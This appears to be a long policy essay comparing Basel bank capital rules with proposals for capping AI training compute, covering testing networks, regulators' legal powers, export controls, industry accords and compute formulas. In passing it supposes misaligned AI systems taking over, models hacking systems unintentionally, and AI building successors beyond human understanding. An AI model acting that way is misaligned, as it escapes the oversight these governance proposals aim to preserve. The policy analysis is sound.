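On 29 June 2007 Northern Rock's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, cleared the bank to use its own models under Basel II. Because few of the bank's borrowers had defaulted, the models gave most of its mortgages a far lower risk weight than Basel I's 50%. On paper, its risk-weighted assets shrank by more than two-fifths. On 25 July the bank announced that it had surplus capital and would raise its interim dividend by 30.3%.

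The markets that funded Northern Rock froze in August. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next morning savers were queuing outside its branches to withdraw their money. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

Northern Rock's problem was funding, which the Basel capital ratio did not measure, and it cancelled the higher dividend before paying it, so the approval did not cause the run. But its supervisor had let it plan to return capital to shareholders just before the funding problem appeared. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, in its 2008 report *The Run on the Rock*, said that the supervisor had been wrong to let the bank weaken its balance sheet at a time when the supervisor was itself worried about liquidity.

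### Simple rules, more capital or better models

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for simpler rules in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations about wind and gravity, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, and Haldane thought bank regulators could learn from such simple rules. Basel I was 30 pages long and Basel III was 616. A large bank's models might contain thousands of figures estimated from only a few years of data, and such models can fit the past very closely but still predict badly. Among about 100 large banks, the plain leverage ratio before the crisis predicted which would fail better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Haldane wanted regulators to rely more on the leverage ratio and much less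 on banks' models.

The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig were more concerned with the amount of capital. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) they proposed that banks fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with equity. The bank with 400 of assets in the earlier examples would need 80 to 120 of capital, compared with 12 under Basel III's leverage ratio. Bankers object that equity is expensive. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders demand high returns partly because banks borrow so much, and would accept less from a safer bank. Debt is cheap for banks largely because interest is tax-deductible and creditors expect a government rescue, so taxpayers bear part of the cost. The committee found that funding costs fell most at the banks that started with the least capital, which fits this argument, but the increases it studied were much smaller than those Admati and Hellwig want.

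When the committee proposed to restrict models, the IIF, the banks' main international association, defended risk-sensitive rules. It argued that banks also use capital requirements to set prices, plan their business and pay their staff, so if the requirements stop following risk, those decisions will too (IIF, 2016). The association speaks for banks that gained from the models, but its argument has merit. Under a leverage ratio alone, a bank that replaced government bonds with company loans would need no extra capital. Such a ratio puts every asset in a single category, so it encourages the same cherry-picking as Basel I on a larger scale.

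Basel III combines the two approaches, with a leverage ratio and a floor under the models' results. In its 2022 evaluation, the Basel Committee judged that none of the Basel III requirements was redundant but acknowledged that the framework had become more complex. Behn and colleagues, in a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, doubt that more complexity will make banks safer and prefer simpler, more transparent rules.

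Their own evidence also supports a narrower conclusion, that regulators could use banks' rankings of borrowers and set the level of risk themselves. The German models that supervisors had approved were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low, and the 32 banks in the 2013 exercise ranked borrowers in much the same order. Much higher capital would also make errors in the models less dangerous, which is a strong practical point in favour of Admati and Hellwig.

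### The measure and the risk

Regulators care about whether a bank can survive its losses, and they limit its capital ratio because it is a proxy they can measure. Once the limit applies, banks look for the cheapest way to satisfy it, and the ratio becomes a poorer guide to safety. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who also wrote the history of the Basel Committee.

In the German study, interest rates reflected risk better than the reported probabilities did, because no capital requirement depended on the rates, which supervisors did not collect. A regulator who limits a proxy should therefore also track the underlying risk with a measure that the rule does not use, and compare the two regularly. A cap on training compute would give developers a strong reason to get more capability out of each operation, so regulators would have to test what the models can do as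 well as count the operations.

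## Which AI authorities could form such a network, and what powers do they have?

Nine countries and the European Union already have a network that compares methods of testing AI models. Most of them are represented by a research institute that cannot give orders to developers. Other agencies can fine AI companies or keep a model off the market, but none of the main ones has clear legal authority to forbid a training run for using too much compute.

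### The testing network

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

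The members have tested models together three times. The United States, the UK and Singapore led a pilot on a single model shortly before the launch. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. The second exercise, in February 2025, measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyberattacks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and UK AISI does not list it among those in the third.

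In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices for automated tests. It met again in Seoul in July, around the time it completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, how to keep two evaluators' results comparable and how to get a model to show its full ability. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

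This is a reasonable start, since bank supervisors also spent years comparing measurements before they agreed on minimum capital levels. But the guidance covers testing what a model can do. Auditing the compute used in a training run would require other skills and access to the developer's records.

### Who would represent China

China is not a member. Sheehan recounts in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that before the 2024 launch, foreign experts told Chinese colleagues that China would need an AI safety institute to be considered for an invitation. Several parts of the bureaucracy competed to run one, but the government eventually settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which opened in February 2025. Its founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory,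 according to Tsinghua University.

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, although some of its member institutions do (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Its leaders have credibly said they have government support, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear. CnAISDA may also lose its role abroad, since *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a post in the Geopolitechs newsletter, expects a new world AI organisation led by China to replace it.

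The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, is the agency with real power over Chinese AI companies. It requires developers to register their models and have them tested before release. For years it looked mostly for politically unwelcome content, but in the past two years it has also begun to address cyberattacks, AI agents and the loss of human control. The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates AI policy across ministries and helps plan the country's computing infrastructure.

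Sheehan sees a recurring problem in that the most powerful Chinese officials often have little experience dealing with foreigners, and those who know the Americans well often have little power. CnAISDA would fit easily into the existing network, but a committee that set compute limits would need the CAC or the Commission to take part, and probably both.

There is an obstacle on the American side too. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering authoritarian influence among CAISI's aims in the network. (NIST is the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs.)

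### What each authority can do

The table includes both testing bodies and regulators. Testing bodies examine a model with the developer's permission and report what they find, while regulators can demand access and penalize developers that refuse.

| Authority | Legal basis | Can it demand information? | Can it inspect or test? | Can it block? | Can it fine? | Could it limit training compute today? |
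|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, about exports | Yes, for exports | Exports and, on a disputed reading, access to a model | Yes | No |
| US: CAISI | Instructions from the commerce secretary | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| EU: the European Commission's AI Office | AI Act of 2024 | Yes | Yes | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
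| UK: AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| China: CAC | Rules on algorithms and generative AI | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes | Not under these rules, which cover services for the public |
| Japan: national government | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | It can ask, and companies are supposed to cooperate | It can look into harmful cases | No | No | No |
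| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | It can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | No |

The EU comes closest to having a single body that can both test and enforce. The AI Office took part in the network's third exercise and ran some of the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly before training ends, that a model will cross the AI Act's compute threshold. But the Act governs models that companies put on the European market, and the Commission cannot refuse permission for a training run. Most frontier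 training also takes place in the United States.

South Korea's ministry has a fairly complete set of powers on paper, but a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier training run could treat a $20,000 fine as a small fee.

In the United States, some of the binding rules come from the states. The law firm Pillsbury points to laws on frontier models in California and New York, and to a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Neither state law caps training compute. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York is placing its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor.

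### Washington's control over releases

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

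The threshold depends on hacking ability, not compute. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy site, observed that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence without an existing or new statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to reach much the same result. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company announced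 on 1 July that the government had lifted the controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The department cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 export act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over such remote access, which suggests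 the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a foreign user receives. The user gets answers to questions, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. The government could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. But the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. An early analysis in Lawfare was more favourable to the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

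The objections look stronger than the defence. Even so, export law can evidently stop a release quickly, since the models went offline within hours and the first lawsuit took eleven days. It would be a much weaker basis for a compute cap, because a company that trains a model in Texas for its own use exports nothing. The department could make training harder by denying foreign engineers access to the model, but that would hamper small training runs as much as large ones.

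On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the order of events supports its reading.

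The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a network of regulators could hardly work. The secrecy would also prevent the kind of peer review the Basel Committee uses, because foreign reviewers cannot compare a classified threshold with an agreed standard.

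### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

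1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including the risk that it hacks other systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

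The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open whether the measures will later become law. None of the four layers limits the size of training runs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". Large banks organise their controls in much the same way, with a risk department, internal and external auditors and a board committee. However, banks also answer to a public supervisor who can overrule all of these, and the accord has no such supervisor.

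### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two weeks earlier, Amodei (2026) had proposed something closer to a supervisor in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first is to place outside evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, inside each frontier company with roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate. The third is to try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

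Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Other major companies have since promised to give outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Dave Karpf rejected the comparison a few days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that their monitoring works because heavy fines back it. An evaluator invited by a company has no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the companies pay them as well as their own engineers, they lose their independence, but if they earn a fifth as much, they will soon apply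 for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Karpf is right about authority. A company can withdraw an evaluator's invitation, and is most likely to do so when the evaluator has found a problem that would be expensive for the company. His point about pay distinguishes AI from banking less well. Bank examiners also earn much less than many of the people they examine, and some later join banks, so a legal mandate does not solve that problem. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would help more, since no single company would pay its own evaluators.

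Mandatory supervision can also fail when supervisors lack the right information, as it did with the German banks' models. An embedded evaluator with access to a company's computing records could detect a breach of a compute cap more easily than a flaw in a model's alignment, because operations can be counted. Even a voluntary scheme could therefore show how much compute companies use before any legal limit takes effect.

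### What bank supervisors could do in 1974 and 1988

Only some of the bank supervisors who formed the Basel Committee had strong legal powers. West Germany's supervisor had such powers. It closed Herstatt in June 1974 by withdrawing the bank's licence, and it limited most lending to 18 times a bank's capital. American agencies could examine banks on site and order them to stop unsafe practices, but their capital targets were informal. Britain had no general licensing law for banks until 1979, and the Bank of England relied largely on persuasion.

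By 1988 most of the gaps in bank regulators' powers had closed. A European directive of 1977 required member states to license banks. In 1978 the US Congress gave its bank regulators broader powers to impose fines, and in 1983 it gave them explicit power to set minimum capital. Britain's Banking Act of 1987 let the Bank of England demand information and withdraw a bank's authorisation. Japan's Ministry of Finance still relied mainly on official guidance, which Japanese banks rarely refused.

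The British AI Security Institute depends on cooperation, as the Bank of England did in 1974. But a bank that defied the Bank of England risked losing access to emergency credit, while a developer that turns the institute away loses very little. This supports Karpf's argument, though the penalty need not be a fine. Banks complied in large part because they risked losing a licence or a source of credit, and most AI authorities have nothing similar to withhold.

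The EU's powers are closer to those of a bank supervisor in 1988, except that the EU controls access to a market rather than the activity itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can also block a public service, but its published AI rules do not cover a model that a company trains and keeps for internal use. The Chinese leadership could probably impose a compute limit by instruction, without a new statute, but foreign regulators would then have little published law to check.

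### What legislatures would have to pass first

The order in which legislators create these powers matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal AI rules and found that it read like a list of duties but was really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, for example, depended on steps that had to come first. A compute cap has prerequisites of its own:

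1. The law defines a training run, sets the rule for counting operations and names an agency to enforce it.
2. Developers and data centre owners report planned runs above a certain size and keep records that the agency can inspect.
3. The agency can refuse permission for a run and stop one that has already begun, and the developer can appeal to a court.
4. Penalties are large enough to matter next to the cost of a frontier run. They could include a ban on selling the resulting model.
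5. The cap covers training that a company carries out abroad.
6. The agency may share confidential records with its foreign counterparts, subject to protection for trade secrets.

The first two could pass on their own. The US government required reports on large training runs under the 2023 executive order that Trump revoked. That order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, so a president might be able to restore the requirement without Congress. The power to refuse permission for a run would almost certainly need a new statute.

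The EU could amend the AI Act, but the Parliament and the Council would have to approve the change. Britain and Japan would have to give an agency binding powers over frontier developers for the first time. A US statute would matter most because the United States has most of the hardware. The Center for American Progress describes two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at federal rules. It wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and open to review by the courts.

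Such a law has some support inside the industry. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not endorse a compute cap or any other particular limit.

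American bank regulators got explicit power over capital after they lost in court. The lawsuit over Anthropic's models could have a similar effect if the government loses, since Congress would then have to decide whether to give an agency such powers. A law written in response would probably cover the release of dangerous models, and legislators would have to add authority over training separately.

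## What would the limit measure, and what would it miss?

A law that caps training compute has to define whose operations to count, when to start counting and how to treat a model built on another. Banks learned to lower their risk weights without taking less risk, and AI developers would have a similar incentive to work around these definitions.

### The 2023 target

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed that humanity should keep growth in the compute used in training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. The cap would grow by a factor of about 1.58 each year, doubling every 18 months and increasing 100-fold in a decade. At the time, frontier training compute was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold.

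Nardo borrowed the idea from the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which gave governments and companies a common number even when they disagreed about policy. The post therefore doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the limit, but it does give a formula:

log10(cap) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

For 2026 the right-hand side is 24.8, so the cap is 10^24.8, or about 6×10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is about 80 times that, and the formula would not allow a run of that size until the middle of 2035. Even GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.8×10^25 FLOP, was over the limit when it came out, and OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it. Nardo saw the delay as a benefit, arguing that the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock like ChatGPT.

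The starting point of 10^24 FLOP is roughly the size of the largest runs in 2022. Nardo backdated it because a baseline set at the largest run on the day of the agreement would reward stalling by anyone who wanted a looser limit. At the present fivefold annual growth, a year of stalling would make the baseline five times larger. The cap would start growing a year later, but with Nardo's growth factor it would still be about 3.2 times larger on any later date than it would have been without the delay.

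A reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* objected that everyone who had not already built a GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. One reply was that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. But those powers, unlike OpenAI, could threaten countries that refused to go along, as someone pointed out in another comment. The objection is serious because today Nardo's cap would stop newcomers from training anything close to the models that the leaders already have and could keep selling.

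### A specimen standard

A committee could keep the backdated baseline but choose a more recent date. The table sets out a specimen standard on that basis.

| Choice | Specimen rule | Who would want a different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose compute | All compute that a developer and its affiliates use for a model, in any country, on their own or rented chips | Developers with access to data centres in lax countries |
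| Which operations | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data; a model built on an earlier one inherits its total | Companies that adapt large open models |
| Period | From a run's first operation to its last, compared with the cap on the day the run began | Developers with long training runs |
| Baseline | 5×10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2026, the same for every developer | Leaders that want to keep their distance from the rest |
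| Growth factor | 2 a year | Developers whose stock of chips is growing faster |

This gives a cap of 10^27 FLOP on 1 January 2027, 2×10^27 a year later and 4×10^27 a year after that.

The standard applies to the company that uses the chips because developers rent much of their compute from others. The rule on inherited totals, which comes from Nardo, prevents a developer from dividing one long run into several short ones that each stay under the cap. Nardo also added up the totals of separate models that work together as one. The burden on small companies would be light. If one adapted an open model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP, it could still add 10^26 of its own in January 2027, which is far more than most could afford.

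The period matters more as training runs get longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. If the cap doubles every year, a nine-month run would be allowed about 1.7 times as much compute under the cap in force on its last day as under the cap in force on its first.

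The baseline could instead be individual, with each developer allowed to double its own largest run every year. This would favor the leaders, because a company whose largest run was a tenth of the leader's would remain at a tenth for as long as the rule lasted. Under a common ceiling, it could grow tenfold in a year and catch up. The specimen also avoids most of the problem with Nardo's cap, since its ceiling for January 2027 is about as high as the largest reported run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP. If the committee dated the same baseline a year later, no developer could start a run of that size until almost the end of 2027.

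Equal ceilings on single runs would still leave the United States with a large advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. The extra chips can run more experiments at once and more AI workers throughout the economy, and the ceilings would not restrict either use.

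A growth factor of 2 is lower than the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. If a developer's stock of chips grew as fast as those sales, the largest run it could support would almost double relative to the cap in three years. This unused capacity, called a compute overhang, would allow a sudden jump. Some of Nardo's readers worried about this and wanted the limit to grow at least as fast as the hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the overhang is dangerous only if regulators suddenly lift the limit, or someone evades it, and progress can then catch up to where it would have been. A higher growth factor would reduce the overhang but also slow developers less.

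### What the count leaves out

A limit on pretraining compute alone would miss much of what makes current models useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and they adjust it according to the results. Kaplan notes that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Many of the operations go into the attempts. DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were an extreme early case, using most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI left both out of its trend for frontier models because the two alone would have distorted it. The specimen counts such attempts, but an auditor would have to distinguish them from ordinary use of the model.

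Synthetic data is harder to count fairly. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to have an existing model write training material for a new one. The specimen adds the 10^25 to the new model's total but ignores the compute used to train the older model, even though the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities. Late entrants gain the most from this. AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers. Regulators could assign part of the older model's compute to the new one, but they would have to decide how much. They would also have to decide how to treat chatbot-written text that a developer had merely collected from the internet.

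Training compute totals don't include inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A model given an hour to work on a problem can solve things it would get wrong in a minute, with no additional training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the size of pretraining runs would become less effective as companies turned to this kind of reasoning. He also noted that the EU's AI Act regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from systems and agents built from them. His essay gave considerable weight to reports that progress from pretraining was stalling, which has not happened. But the problem he identified remains even if pretraining keeps improving, because developers can combine it with longer reasoning.

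Inference also speeds up research, because AI agents now help design their successors. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A company at its training cap could run such agents on its spare chips.

### Effective compute

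Better algorithms get more capability from each operation. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year, according to a 2024 estimate cited in Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Effective compute adjusts for this, and its yearly growth is the product of two factors:

growth in effective compute = g × a

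Here g is the factor by which training compute grows each year, and a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If g is 2 and a is 3, effective compute grows 6-fold a year. The table compares several limits, assuming that algorithms keep improving at the same rate and that progress depends only on effective compute.

| Training compute per year | Effective compute per year | Effective compute over three years | Time needed for a gain that now takes 12 months |
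|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (present trend) | 15-fold | 3,375-fold | 12 months |
| 2-fold (specimen) | 6-fold | 216-fold | 18 months |
| 1.58-fold (Nardo's factor) | 4.8-fold | about 107-fold | 21 months |
| No growth | 3-fold | 27-fold | 30 months |
| Falls by a third | 2-fold | 8-fold | 47 months |

Under the specimen, a year of progress would therefore take about a year and a half. Even if training runs stopped growing entirely, it would take only two and a half years. If AI research assistants doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold a year to 9-fold, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year under the specimen, faster than it does today without a limit.

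Nardo anticipated this with a proposed measure, the "effective training footprint", which multiplies a model's total by k if a major innovation has cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of k. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a developer would have to cut its actual training compute by almost half every year to stay within an annual growth limit of 1.58-fold. By 2026 the cap would permit about 8×10^22 FLOP of actual computing, roughly 1/6,000 of what Grok 4 used.

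It would also be hard to administer. An auditor can count operations from records, but k depends on the task used to compare the old and new methods, and researchers usually learn its value only after the innovation has spread. One suggestion in the discussion below Nardo's post was to track a basket of benchmark tests, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods, and adjust the compute limit accordingly. A commenter pointed out that developers might then concentrate on abilities outside the basket.

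Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's Pachocki proposed as the measure for common limits, does capture better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining. A developer that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss would still face the same loss limit. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so a loss limit would miss that part of training, which the specimen counts.

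### Could a cap slow the algorithms too?

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a strict enough cap might slow algorithmic progress as well. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this with 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the paper that introduced each one, he estimated how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various caps.

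The amounts of compute were small. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Training Grok 4 took more than 10 million times as much. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that the new version ran faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

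Barnett considered two severe limits. One would cap total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the other would cap a research group's hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips. Either limit would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study has gaps, which he acknowledges. Papers report successful experiments and leave out the failures, and confirming that an idea works at full scale can take far more compute than discovering it. He had no access to the private research of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and he did not study reinforcement learning. These gaps suggest that research needs more compute than he counted. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and turn to ideas that need less compute to test.

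The compute used to develop innovations is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year for those that need a significant amount. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow research. The specimen's cap at the start of 2028 is 2,000 times higher, and it applies to each run instead of to a laboratory's experiments as a whole, so it would barely slow algorithmic research directly. The cap might even speed up that research, because chips that a developer could not use for a larger training run would be free for experiments.

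If regulators delay training runs while research continues, unused software improvements pile up, and the next permitted run benefits from all of them at once. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". It can make a cap on training runs more fragile. Rivals can also steal or copy the improvements before the next run.

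### Capping the share spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company use no more than a fixed share of its compute for capabilities research, which includes experiments, preparing data, training more capable models and running AI agents that help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and gives larger shares to safety research and monitoring misuse.

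Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by one year. The intelligence explosion is the point at which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement. The main advantage of capping this share instead of training runs is that it also includes experiments and AI research agents, so companies cannot simply move their chips from training to those uses.

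However, a cap on research's share of compute would not stop research compute from growing. If the example company cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute, its research compute would fall by about three-quarters, but if its total compute doubled every year, research compute would return to its old level in just over two years. Regulators who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the share or also limit the total. The share cap also favors large companies, because 15% of a very large stock of chips can exceed everything a small competitor owns.

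Compute for more safety research can also come from serving customers less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones the benefits to customers. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. In the model's baseline, moving customers' compute to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

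This is an argument against sacrificing a lot for delay, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In Gan's model, the regulator cannot delay any capability past a deadline, which largely rules out the long slowdown that Dean and Larsen hope to start. The model also assumes that extra safety research reliably makes AI safer, which is part of what advocates of a slowdown and their critics disagree about.

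A limit on training runs could still supplement a limit on research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below that cap, and a separate cap on each training run as a backstop against evasion. The hard caps are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned systems, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually. The specimen standard would work better as a backstop of this kind than on its own.

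### Making new models wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) prefers to restrict what companies do with a new model. He proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

The target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei regards this as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used their models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and he sees no reason to forbid that. At the other, models might build their successors without human involvement or understanding, which he considers dangerous and perhaps possible soon. A waiting period is meant to draw a line between these extremes. He opposes a complete pause because he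 thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. A Reuters report in The Straits Times interpreted the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

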